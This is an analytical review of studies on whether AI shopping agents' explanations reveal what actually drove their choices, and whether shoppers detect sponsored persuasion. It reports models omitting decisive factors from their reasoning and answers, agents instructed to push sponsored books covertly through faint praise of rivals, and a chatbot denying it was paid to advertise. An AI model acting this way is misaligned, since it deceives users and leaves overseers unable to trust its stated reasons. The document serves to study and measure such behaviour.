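Suppose that in the earbuds test the agent switched to B in 60 pairs and away from it in 10. The test statistic is (60 − 10)²/(60 + 10) ≈ 36, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level. Arcuschin and colleagues set a stricter threshold because they tested many factors at once. They then read the reasoning in the changed pairs and flagged a factor if it appeared as a justification in no more than 30 per cent of those pairs.

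All seven models tested, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had at least one unmentioned influence on their decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence gave the applicant a minority religion rather than a majority one, but it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debt as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. A shopping agent could similarly call B's $80 price "premium" in one run and "overpriced" in the next, and either remark would look reasonable alone.

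Nobody knows the true causes of a real model's choices, so Arcuschin and colleagues also planted biases in Gemma 3 27B to test their procedure. Their instructions told the model either to hide the bias or to state it openly. The procedure found 85 per cent of the hidden biases and never flagged an openly stated one. They did not try it on shopping, but that would only require measuring a different outcome.

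### Comparing each factor's effect with its mentions

Counting mentions of a sponsor works when the experimenter already suspects that the sponsor influences the recommendation. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) instead compares all the factors in a question. A second language model lists the factors and rewrites the question with one changed or removed. Each factor then gets two scores.

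The causal effect measures how far the model's answers shift when the factor changes. For a question x and a factor C, it is

CE(x, C) = average over c′ of Σ P(y | x with c′) ln[ P(y | x with c′) / P(y | x) ],

where y runs over the possible answers and c′ over the factor's alternative values. The sum, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the answers do not shift and grows as they do. If removing the sponsorship takes B's share of choices from 65 to 40 per cent, the effect is

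0.40 ln(0.40/0.65) + 0.60 ln(0.60/0.35) ≈ 0.13.

The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations, across the original and altered questions, that imply the factor mattered. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two scores across all the factors. It is close to 1 when the explanations mostly cite the factors that mattered, and negative when they mostly cite the ones that didn't.

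One of their questions is who is "generally incompetent", a rich man checking the oven at a bake sale or a low-income man asking for help with the measurements. The table gives the two scores for GPT-3.5 and for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

| Factor | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
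| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| How wealthy each man was | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |
| Faithfulness | 0.72 | | −0.34 | |

GPT-4o always cited what the men were doing, which hardly mattered, and never cited their wealth, which mattered most. Its explanations said that the question was too ambiguous to answer. But once the researchers removed the men's wealth, GPT-4o often picked the man who asked for help. The mention of wealth had evidently helped to trigger its refusal, probably because of safety training, and the explanations left that out. (The plain correlation of GPT-4o's figures is −0.5. The published score is milder because the statistical model pools information across questions.)

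On 30 questions about social groups, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, scored highest both times, but the intervals around these scores overlap so much that the ranking could easily be due to chance. Telling the models to avoid stereotypes did not make their explanations more faithful.

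The simpler count also works on data from Matton and colleagues, who asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times which of two candidates was better qualified as a nurse. It chose candidate B in 74 per cent of runs when B was a woman and in 30 per cent when the researchers swapped the genders. Gender therefore decided at least 44 choices in every hundred, and none of its explanations mentioned gender.

The count has an advantage over the correlation for checking a sponsor, because the correlation depends only on the pattern of mentions and not on how frequent they are. In an invented example, sponsorship has twice the effect of price, rating has no effect, and the reasons mention them 8, 4 and 0 per cent of the time respectively. The correlation is a perfect 1, although 92 per cent of the reasons leave out the main cause. The correlation is more useful for finding omissions that nobody thought to look for.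 But it needs factors that the experimenter can change separately, which may be difficult for a brand and the quality it suggests.

### What shopping agents write before they choose

In an appendix to their ABxLab study, Cherep and colleagues had GPT-4o read the agents' written thinking and memory notes and record which factors each agent mentioned and which seemed to decide the choice. Mentions of price, rating and nudges agreed well with the effects measured in the experiments, but it was hard to see in the text the suspected order of priority, which was ratings, then price, then the nudge. GPT-4o also assigned many decisions to "other" factors, which Cherep and colleagues think may mean it misread some of the text. They treat the analysis as preliminary and trust the experiments more.

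Agreement between averages is encouraging but doesn't test individual reasons. An agent could mention the nudge in runs where it made no difference and omit it in runs where it was decisive, and the averages would still match. The judge could count a nudge as decisive only if the notes mentioned it, so the results could not show an influence that the notes left out. The agents also had instructions to record information about every product in memory. In one published trace, the agent listed the price, stock level and no-returns policy for a pair of headphones. The no-returns policy was a nudge, but listing it is not the same as giving it as a reason. Pairing each note with its run, and counting as in the earbuds example, would test more directly whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

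*The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) reports that agents shopping according to a personal value, such as frugality, stopped searching once they found an item they could justify by that value. When nothing on view suited the value, the justifications became superficial, and an agent might reason that organic milk is innovative. But one agent wrote in its log, "I selected the first product," and then named a gallon of milk. Most shoppers would think that a poor reason, but it could well be the real reason for the agent's choice.

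An article in Search Engine Journal describes a test from November 2026 in which nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google shopped for Christmas presents. Each shelf had ten invented listings, in an order that changed on every trip. On some trips one listing was an obvious fake, priced at a quarter of the usual price or less, with a perfect rating from tens of thousands of reviews. When the fake was listed first, the models bought it 209 times out of 324. In other positions they bought it 34 per cent of the time. At that rate they would have bought it about 110 times out of 324, so being first caused at least 99 or so of the 209 purchases. If fewer than 99 of the reasons the models gave for those purchases mention the position, some of them must have left out a real cause. The tester has published every request and answer, so anyone could count how many mention it.

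The models also wrote 315 times that a deal looked suspicious, but bought the fake anyway in 137 of those cases (43 per cent). Across all trips where a fake was on offer, they bought it 37 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough because some models did not show their reasoning, so their trips count only towards the second figure. Still, an auditor who read only the reasoning might overestimate how cautiously these agents buy.

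Good recommendations are not evidence of good reasons either. *Beyond Ranking Accuracy* (2026) tested language models on predicting which products customers would buy again. Models that scored the products well did not necessarily choose their supporting evidence well. The study judged that evidence, such as the time since the last purchase, by its relevance to what customers did, not by whether it influenced the model's predictions.

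### Has visible reasoning become more reliable?

Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 that faithfulness has several valid definitions, depending on how researchers measure it. Much of the evidence comes from exam questions. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a biasing feature in the prompt, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, could sway a model without appearing in its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extended this in 2025 to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length. When a hint added to a multiple-choice question changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

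Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of the 10,276 answers that a hint had changed. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference.

The figures of 25 per cent in 2025 and 70 in 2026 come from studies too different to show a rise. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in one and 74.8 in the other. Young's hints were more explicit, his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model itself may have been updated. Comparisons within his study are safer. It includes an older and a newer model from each of two families, and he scored them with both Claude Sonnet 4 and keyword rules backed by a panel of three other models.

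| Model | Acknowledged hint, Claude judge | Acknowledged hint, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (older) | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (newer) | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| QwQ-32B (older) | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B (newer) | 68.3% | 98.9% |

The newer model did better in both families by both measures, which is modest evidence of improvement. But the study covers only two families and no closed models from 2026, which many commercial shopping agents use. Zhang and colleagues found a low rate of deceptive reports for GPT-6 Astra, which is encouraging, but they measured whether an agent accurately reports what it saw and did. An agent can do that and still leave out what influenced its choice. Arcuschin and colleagues also found no gain from training a model to reason, since QwQ-32B had as many unmentioned biases on the loan task as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, its counterpart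 without that training.

How often models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. They acknowledged a hint supposedly taken from a stolen answer key 79.4 per cent of the time, an opinion attributed to a Stanford professor 53.9 per cent of the time, and a claim about the model's own earlier answer 35.5 per cent of the time. The professor's opinion is the closest of these to the expert endorsements and shop badges that sway purchasing agents, so shopping agents might acknowledge such influences less often than the overall average suggests. The percentages themselves don't transfer directly to shopping.

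For shoppers, the largest gap in Young's results is between the reasoning and the answer. A keyword count found the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning traces but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young concludes that models recognise the influence and systematically suppress it. The answers may instead omit the hint because the prompt asked for one option out of four, and a short answer has little room for reasons. Either way, most shoppers see only the answer, so they get much less information. An audit should therefore report the two rates separately.

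The length of the reasoning is no guide to its faithfulness. Chen and colleagues found that unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer, while Young found no consistent relationship between the typical length of a model's reasoning and how faithful it was.

### What the count cannot settle

An agent might write, "B is sponsored, but I chose it for its reviews." This would count as an acknowledgement in a simple tally of mentions, but if the sponsorship decided the choice, it is a denial. In the earbuds example, if only 8 of the 20 mentions gave the sponsorship as a reason, the minimum number of choices that the sponsorship caused without the agent admitting it would rise from 30 to 42.

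This distinction probably explains some of the disagreement between Young's two measures. His keyword rules count any reference to the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. For the professor's opinion, the keyword rules gave 97.3 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 53.9 per cent. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), compared three methods on the same answers. According to Young's summary, their agreement on this hint was as low as 0.06, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People find the judgement hard too. When two of the researchers on the Arcuschin study independently labelled 100 samples, their agreement was 0.74 on the same scale.

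Indirect wording causes a similar problem. If the cue is a "Best seller" badge and the agent writes "a popular choice", the phrase may refer to the badge or to the number of reviews. Runs without the badge show how often the word appears anyway. If, in an invented example, "popular" appears in 30 per cent of reasons without the badge and 35 per cent with it, most uses of the word have nothing to do with the badge.

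Two runs can differ by chance, so it is unsafe to draw conclusions from a single pair. Suppose the agent's choices vary independently from run to run and it picks B 40 per cent of the time without the cue. In 200 pairs of runs on the same page without the cue, about 96 pairs would disagree about B. If one run in each pair included the cue and B's rate in those runs were 65 per cent, the agent would switch to B in about 78 pairs and away from it in about 28. The data would support a net shift of 50 pairs towards B, so it would be a mistake to attribute all 78 switches to the sponsor.

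Young ran each question once without a hint and assumed the hint caused any switch to the suggested answer. He used the models' least random setting, but some switches may still have happened by chance. A model could not truthfully cite the hint as the reason for those, so the study may somewhat understate faithfulness.

*Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) shows how to separate the effect of position from chance. In its experiment, models compared their own car recommendation with one from an online forum, in both orders. Llama-8B chose whichever car came first in both orders in 25.6 per cent of trials. Random choice would produce about that share, and an equal share in which the model chose the second car both times. Llama-8B can have chosen the second car both times in at most 13.4 per cent of trials, so position affected its choices. In the trials that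 position decided, a reason based only on the cars cannot fully explain the choice.

Removing one factor at a time can miss a bias entirely when several factors are each enough to cause it. In an invented example, product B is both sponsored and first in the list, and the agent chooses it 130 times in 200. It still chooses B 130 times without the sponsor label, because the position is enough, and 130 times with B further down the list, because the label is enough. The number falls to 80 only when both are removed. Removing either factor alone would therefore show no effect, and an explanation that mentioned neither would pass as faithful. The experimenter has to test all four combinations to find the effect. A faithful explanation would name both factors and ideally add that either would have been enough.

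### When unfaithful reasoning is still informative

Some researchers think a test for omitted hints is too strict. Baker and colleagues distinguish reasoning that mirrors everything inside the model from reasoning that only correlates with the behaviour a monitor cares about, which is a lower standard and often enough. Sydney Von Arx and Amy Deng made a similar argument in "CoT may be highly informative despite unfaithfulness" (CoT is short for chain of thought), an August 2025 post for METR, which evaluates AI systems.

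The argument is strongest for hard tasks. Emmons and colleagues contrasted reasoning that rationalises an answer with reasoning that computes it. A person can guess the product of two small numbers and invent a justification afterwards, but most people need to write out the steps to multiply two long numbers. If a model likewise cannot finish a task without its written steps, those steps must contain much of the work. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that the steps may still omit some of what influenced the result.

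Choosing between two or ten listings with prices and ratings shown is not hard in this sense. A model can do it without writing anything, and a badge or a top slot can influence the choice without any calculation. The loan decisions that Claude Sonnet 4 justified in opposite ways were much like this, since each required one judgement about a short profile. For such choices, reasoning that sounds sensible is weak evidence of what determined the decision.

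Other parts of shopping are harder. GPT-5.6 Sol did far better at high reasoning effort when Li and colleagues switched on hidden fees and other sales practices, so the extra reasoning evidently helped. In an invented example, compulsory fees bring B to $95, but the agent compares it at $80 throughout its trace. A reader who notices this has probably found the mistake. The trace is useful here even if the badge that drew the agent to B never appears in it.

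An experimenter can test whether a particular agent depends on its reasoning. One way is to turn the reasoning off. If the agent chooses B 130 times with reasoning and 128 times without it, it hardly needed the written steps. Another way is to alter the steps. Lanham and colleagues did this with earlier Claude models by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes, and found that the answer depended on the written reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. For the earbuds, the experimenter could change "A costs $50" to "A costs $95" in the agent's notes and let it continue. If its choice stayed the same, the price comparison in the notes probably did not produce it. Cherep and colleagues collected the notes that such a test would need, but analysed them without altering them.

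An auditor can check what the agent looked at without relying on its explanation, because the record of its clicks shows which pages it opened and when it stopped. In the large catalogue, GPT-5.6 Sol never got past the first page of results. The click record was enough to find this fault, whatever reason the agent gave for its purchase.

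## Testing whether shoppers notice the bias

An agent that doesn't mention the sponsor when explaining a recommendation does less harm if shoppers can tell that the recommendation is biased. To test whether they can, experimenters bias an agent on purpose, let people shop with it, and ask what they noticed.

The answers give two measures. The noticing rate is the share of people who report bias when it was present. Identification accuracy is how often the products named by those who report bias are the promoted ones. Someone who distrusts every shopping site would report bias each time but could only guess which product was promoted.

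### Advertising that people missed before

Researchers studied similar questions in other media long before people used AI agents to shop. In 2016, Wojdynski and Evans tested whether readers could recognise native advertising, which is paid content that looks like the articles around it. In one of their experiments, fewer than one in ten readers recognised such an article as advertising. Readers were more likely to recognise it when the label used clearer words such as "sponsored", or when it appeared in the middle or at the bottom of the page instead of at the top.

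Similarly, when Lewandowski and colleagues showed screenshots of Google results to a representative sample of 1,000 German internet users in 2018, only a small percentage could reliably tell the ads from the other results. Unlabelled rankings are even harder to judge. Epstein and Robertson reported in 2015 that biased search rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20 per cent or more, and that the bias could be hidden so well that participants showed no awareness of it.

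In 2015, Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users and found that more than half did not know that an algorithm chose which posts appeared in their feed. Some had blamed their friends for the missing posts until the researchers showed them what Facebook had left out.

The most recent medium studied is conversation with an AI agent. Werner, Soraperra and Calvano (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, reported that such agents can significantly shift shoppers' preferences. A larger, later experiment measured this shift separately from whether shoppers noticed the bias.

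### An experiment with 2,012 readers

For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro recruited 2,012 regular eBook readers in the United States in January and February 2026. Each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles and expected to receive it. The software randomly selected one in five of the books each reader saw and secretly marked them as sponsored, so readers who ignored the promotion would have chosen a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

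Readers shopped in one of five ways:

- **Search:** an ordinary search page listed the sponsored books first.
- **Neutral chat:** an AI agent showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first and the catalogue's own descriptions.
- **Persuasive chat:** the agent wrote the descriptions itself, under instructions to push the sponsored book and never admit it.
- **Labelled chat:** the agent pushed just as hard, but readers got a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book.
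- **Subtle chat:** the agent's instructions told it to push the sponsored book without arousing suspicion.

Each chat ran on Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b. The results did not differ significantly between models. The table gives percentages.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticing rate | Identification accuracy | Combined detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
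| Search | 22.4 | 11.7 | 24.4 | 2.9 |
| Neutral chat | 26.8 | 10.7 | 37.6 | 3.6 |
| Persuasive chat | 61.2 | 22.3 | 80.1 | 17.9 |
| Labelled chat | 55.5 | 39.9 | 87.3 | 35.1 |
| Subtle chat | 40.7 | 14.6 | 68.0 | 9.5 |

Listing the sponsored book first made little difference, whether on a search page or in a chat. Instructing the agent to persuade raised the share of sponsored choices by 34 percentage points over the neutral chat. Fewer than a quarter of the readers whose agent had these instructions said they had noticed any bias.

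The share of sponsored choices was 5.7 percentage points lower with the labels and the warning. Salvi and colleagues could not distinguish this difference from no effect, but their 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4, so the labels and warning could still have protected one reader in ten. The researchers also recruited the labelled group a few weeks after the persuasive group, which weakens the comparison.

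Among readers who were shown the labels, 39.9 per cent reported bias, but that figure shouldn't be read as the share who noticed the labels. The survey asked, "Did you notice any bias in the AI shopping assistant recommendations?" A reader could see the label, think the book sounded good anyway and honestly answer no. The label shows that a book has a sponsor, but not that the agent has also talked down the other four. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that readers registered the labels without using them to judge the agent's advice.

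### Faint praise for the rivals

To find out how the agents persuaded people, Salvi and colleagues had three newer language models identify the tactics used in all 1,207 conversations from the persuasive, labelled and subtle groups. They counted a tactic as present only when all three models agreed, and checked the results against two human coders.

In the persuasive chat, the agents used superlatives and emotional language for almost all sponsored books, 96 percentage points more often than for unsponsored ones. They added caveats or warnings to unsponsored books 55 points more often than to sponsored ones, and gave them a flat, minimal description 42 points more often. They also wrote an average of 67 more words about sponsored books. Plainly false claims were rare, with a difference of 3 points between the two groups.

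How the agent treated the rival books was more closely linked to what readers chose. Readers were 20.9 points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the agent hedged about all the unsponsored books and none of the sponsored ones than when it hedged about both equally. The difference was 18.9 points for flat descriptions and 11.8 points for tailoring the pitch to the reader's tastes. Superlatives showed no clear link, probably because nearly every conversation had them, which left little to compare. These are associations and may not be causal, because the agents chose their own tactics. For example, a reader's early interest in a sponsored book might have prompted the agent to hedge about the rest. The two human coders also agreed least about flat descriptions.

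Faint praise is hard for a shopper to notice. Suppose the agent describes B as having "a rich, detailed sound that makes every commute better" and A as "wireless earbuds with a charging case" (invented examples). A shopper wary of overselling might discount the first description a little, but the second looks neutral because it contains no false statements or enthusiasm that might raise suspicion.

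The subtle agents were told to keep their descriptions similar in length, and the gap in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8. These agents lost much of their influence but still sold sponsored books 14 points more often than the neutral chat. Shoppers noticed bias only 4 points more often than with the neutral chat, a difference that could be due to chance. An operator can therefore make bias harder to detect by accepting fewer sponsored sales.

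### Keeping the book or taking a dollar

After choosing, each reader could keep the book or swap it for $1. If the persuasive agents had talked readers into books they did not want, more readers in those groups should have taken the money. About 38 per cent kept their book in each of the three persuasive groups, compared with 33 per cent after a search and 30 per cent after the neutral chat. None of the differences was statistically significant.

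Salvi and colleagues' conclusion that persuasion generated genuine conviction seems too strong, because the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40 and more than 60 per cent of readers in every group accepted a dollar in place of their book. The result supports the narrower claim that readers with a persuasive agent valued their choices about as much as the other readers did.

The readers then learned which books had been sponsored and could decide again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in each persuasive group, by 3.2 points in the neutral chat and by 1.2 points in the search group, where the fall could be chance. The falls look small because most people had already taken the dollar. Of the roughly 152 readers in the persuasive chat who had kept their book, 26 (about 17 per cent) now gave it up, compared with 10 of 133 (about 8 per cent) in the search group. The labelled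 group reacted as strongly as the others, although its members had known all along that some books had sponsors. They evidently learned something from the debriefing that they had not learned from the labels, though its mention of manipulation may also have put some of them off.

The cash test provides little evidence about whether sponsorship leads to worse purchases. The catalogue came from readers' lists of the best books of the decade, and sponsorship was assigned at random, so the experiment had no equivalent of earbuds B, which cost more than A and have a lower rating. Participants also didn't spend their own money. Salvi and colleagues add that they tested only one kind of product in a single session, and that a real advertiser who matched sponsored products to each shopper's tastes could well be more persuasive. The agents' instructions also claimed that participants had consented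 to deception, which may have made the models more likely to hide the sponsor than they would be for an ordinary shop.

### How the detection score is built

Salvi and colleagues summarise detection in one score. Each reader who reported bias saw a list of the books from their session and ticked those the agent had seemed to favour. The reader's score is the share of ticked books that were in fact sponsored. A reader who reported no bias scores zero. The average over the whole group is then

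noticing rate × identification accuracy = 0.223 × 0.801 ≈ 0.179,

or 17.9 per cent for the persuasive chat. (In some of the other groups the product differs slightly from the published score, because the published figures are averages over five models.)

The 80.1 per cent is an average share of books, not the percentage of these readers who were right. A reader who ticked two books, one of them sponsored, scored 50 per cent. A reader who ticked one sponsored book and missed three others scored 100 per cent. The score falls when readers tick unsponsored books but not when they miss sponsored ones, and "17.9 per cent of readers identified the promoted books" describes it only loosely.

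The score combines whether readers reported bias and whether they pointed to the right books, and it is more informative to look at these separately. In the persuasive chat, the score was low mostly because 78 per cent of readers reported no bias. Those who did report bias mostly pointed to the right books. After a search, the readers who reported bias named sponsored books 24.4 per cent of the time, about what guessing would produce.

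A low noticing rate does not by itself show that the agent swayed people who noticed nothing, because the readers it swayed may be the ones who noticed. But compared with the neutral chat, the persuasive agent changed the choices of at least 34.4 per cent of readers, and only 22.3 per cent noticed bias. Even if everyone who noticed had been swayed, at least 12 per cent of the group changed their choice without noticing. For the subtle chat, the same subtraction (13.9 − 14.6) gives a negative number. Unnoticed influence is still likely there, but proving it requires matching each reader's choice with the same reader's answer about bias.

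### The missing false alarms

Every condition promoted some of the books, so the study could not measure how often people report bias when there is none. Some people would probably report it even after a fair session, because they distrust AI or because the question hints that there was something to notice. The noticing rate of 22.3 per cent would be much weaker evidence that shoppers can detect bias if 20 per cent reported it after a fair session than if hardly anyone did.

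Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two situations apart from the readiness to say yes. It calls a correct report of bias a hit and a report of bias after a fair session a false alarm, and measures the ability as

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms).

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A proportion of 50 per cent gives 0, and smaller proportions give negative numbers. If people say yes equally often in both situations, d′ is 0.

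For the persuasive chat, z(0.223) is −0.76. Suppose that 10 per cent of people would report bias after a fair session (an invented rate). Since z(0.10) is −1.28,

d′ = −0.76 − (−1.28) = 0.52.

Someone with this ability who tried one biased and one fair session would correctly say which was which about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. If the false-alarm rate were 20 per cent (also an invented figure), d′ would drop to 0.08, and people could barely tell the sessions apart.

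The rate from the neutral chat can serve as a rough substitute for the missing one. The agent in that chat put sponsored books first but did nothing else to promote them, and 10.7 per cent of readers reported bias. Some of them may have noticed the order, so the rate after a fully fair session is probably no higher. Using 10.7 per cent gives a d′ of about 0.48 for the persuasive chat and 0.19 for the subtle one, suggesting that readers had a modest ability to detect open persuasion and very little ability to detect subtle persuasion.

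The labels raised the noticing rate from 22.3 to 39.9 per cent, but a warning can also make people more suspicious of fair recommendations. If the labels also raised the false-alarm rate from 10 to 25 per cent (both figures are invented), d′ would fall from 0.52 to 0.42. Readers would report more bias but be slightly worse at telling biased sessions from fair ones. The 87.3 per cent identification accuracy among readers who saw labels does not rule this out, because the labels showed them which books to tick.

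To measure the missing false-alarm rate, researchers could add a group of about 400 people who shop with an agent that promotes nothing and answer the same survey. If the rate is near 10 per cent, a group of that size would be enough to estimate it to within about 3 points. Testing labels would require a second such group that also gets the warning.

### Product placement in a chatbot's answers

Tang, Sun and colleagues studied chatbot advertising outside of shopping in *GenAI Advertising* (2024), later published as *Ads that Talk Back* (2025). They built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and could work products into its answers. The 179 participants, recruited online in the United States, believed they were assessing the chatbot's personality. They spent about half an hour on tasks such as making a meal plan, writing a story or drafting a cover letter. Some saw no ads, some saw unlabelled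 ads, and some saw ads with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the answer. Each version ran on either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5, which made six groups of about 30.

The placements averaged almost eight per conversation. Depending on the group, between 67 and 88 per cent of people who got ads noticed products or brands in the answers, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant had seen Coursera and LinkedIn mentioned but "never felt it was sponsored", and assumed the chatbot named them because they were popular. A shopper could explain away a recommendation of B just as easily. A survey that measures only whether people notice products will therefore overstate how alert they are to promotion.

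Only about half of the participants noticed the "Sponsored" link. In the paper, 27 people noticed it and 29 did not, but Tang and colleagues put the share who noticed at 51.7 per cent in later slides. They also put the number who clicked on it at only two in the slides, while the count in the paper varies between three and four. About 18 participants instead asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop. One asked whether it was being paid to advertise, and it answered no.

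Tang and colleagues asked people about the label itself, which makes their study a more direct test of whether people see a label than the survey in the book experiment. About half of the people missed the label. The result applies only to one small link in one corner of the screen, and the researchers were not trying to find the best design.

People who got unlabelled ads in GPT-4o's answers rated the answers as more credible and helpful than people who got answers without ads. Some mistook the advertisers' links for sources. The groups were small, so the ranking could easily change in a larger study, but the result suggests that satisfaction is not a reliable check for bias. The book experiment also suggests this. Readers rated their overall experience with a persuasive agent about as highly as with the neutral one, and higher than with the search page.

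Tang and colleagues included people who saw no ads, which the book experiment did not. But they report the percentages who noticed brands only for the groups with ads, and ordinary answers can mention brands too, so noticing one doesn't necessarily mean noticing an ad. Calculating d′ would require the share of each group who said the chatbot was advertising to them.

### When the agent is merely weak

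Even when no sponsor is involved, a shopper can lose money because the agent is not very good. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether people notice when this happens. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings in an office marketplace, with a budget of $100 each. The agents haggled without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

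Agents running Haiku, the weaker model, got worse deals than those running Opus. For the same item, an Opus agent sold for $2.68 more and bought for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. They were slightly more satisfied with Opus's deals, but the difference was well within the range of chance.

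Anthropic also asked participants to rank the four sets of purchases and sales. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 ranked the Haiku result higher. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage.

The split of 17 to 11 doesn't show whether people preferred the stronger agent's deals or were indifferent. If people had no preference, a sample of 28 would split at least this unevenly about 34 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share who prefer Opus runs from about 42 to 76 per cent, which includes both an even split and a preference of three to one. With 28 people, only a split of 20 to 8 or wider would have been statistically significant. Even if 70 per cent of people in general preferred the stronger agent's results, a sample this small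 would produce such a split only about half the time. Detecting a true preference of 60 per cent reliably would take around 200 people.

A ranking also does not measure noticing, and more participants would not fix that. Someone might prefer the Haiku market because it got them a lamp they liked, while knowing they had overpaid for it. Another person might prefer the Opus market for a similar reason without realizing that the agents differed. The fairness ratings come closer to measuring this, but a buyer who pays $14 for something worth $12 may reasonably call that fair. A direct test would tell people that some agents were weaker and ask them to guess which kind they had. Half the participants would have a weaker agent and half a stronger one, so researchers could calculate d′ from the hits and false alarms.

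These participants also had two advantages over most shoppers: they knew more about AI, and they saw the results of all four markets side by side. A customer whose agent pays $65 for a bike never sees the market in which another agent paid $38.

### Why one shopper sees too little

Bias is a pattern across many choices, and a shopper usually sees only one of those choices. In the earlier invented example, the agent picked B in 70 of 100 runs with the sponsorship and 20 of 100 without it. The experimenter who ran all 200 could see the difference. The shopper saw a single run in which the agent recommended B and praised its reviews, which could have happened with or without the sponsorship.

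An observation is evidence of bias only to the extent that it is more likely with bias than without. If a shopper knew that B had a sponsor, and that a biased agent recommends B 70% of the time and a fair agent 20%, they would have fair reason to be suspicious of a recommendation for B, because a biased agent is 3.5 times as likely to make it. But the shopper doesn't know about the sponsor or the rates. They see only a decent product recommended for a sensible reason, and a fair agent produces that just as often.

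More purchases would help someone who had this information. Let p be the share of sponsored choices from a fair agent and q the share from a biased one. The average evidence that each purchase from a biased agent supplies is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

the same Kullback-Leibler divergence that Matton and colleagues used to measure how much a factor changes a model's answers. For q = 0.7 and p = 0.2 it is 0.58. A shopper who starts out undecided and wants to be 95 per cent sure needs odds of 19 to 1, and ln 19 is 2.94, so about five purchases would do. If the sponsorship only raised the share from 20 to 25 per cent, each purchase would supply 0.0074, and the shopper would need about 400. Few people buy 400 things through one agent before it changes.

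Even the figure of five purchases holds only if the shopper knows which products have sponsors and what a fair agent would have chosen. Experimenters learn both from a counterfactual test. Shoppers lack that comparison, as did the Facebook users in Eslami's study until the researchers showed them the posts missing from their feeds.

If A and B both appear on the page, as in a comparison table, the shopper can still compare them and see that B is the worse deal, whatever the cause. This doesn't work for products like novels, which differ in ways that can't be expressed as numbers.

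### Will people learn with experience?

Most of these participants were encountering a sponsored AI agent for the first time, so shoppers may well get better at spotting one. Salvi and colleagues think that shoppers may gradually notice bias more often as more people learn that agents can persuade, and that this would weaken covert promotion. News reports could speed this up, as could regular purchases of products whose prices are easy to compare, since a shopper whose agent keeps choosing expensive coffee will eventually see the same coffee for less in another shop.

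General experience with AI does not seem to be enough for people to notice bias. In the book experiment, three quarters of the readers used AI assistants at least a few times a week, and in the advertising study 173 of the 179 participants had used ChatGPT before. Longer experience with search engines does not seem to be enough either. Google had been selling ads beside its results for well over a decade when Lewandowski and colleagues found that few people could reliably pick out the ads, even though they were labelled.

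Experience could even make detection harder. Some of the more experienced participants in the advertising study recognised the ads at once because they were used to chatbots without them. One said it was "because most LLMs do not do that". Tang and colleagues note that detection may become harder once mainstream chatbots carry ads and this contrast disappears. Operators could also adapt. If shoppers became better at spotting enthusiastic descriptions, an operator could switch to the subtle version and accept fewer sponsored sales. Shoppers would still benefit because the agent would be less persuasive, but their experience wouldn't help them see what it was doing.

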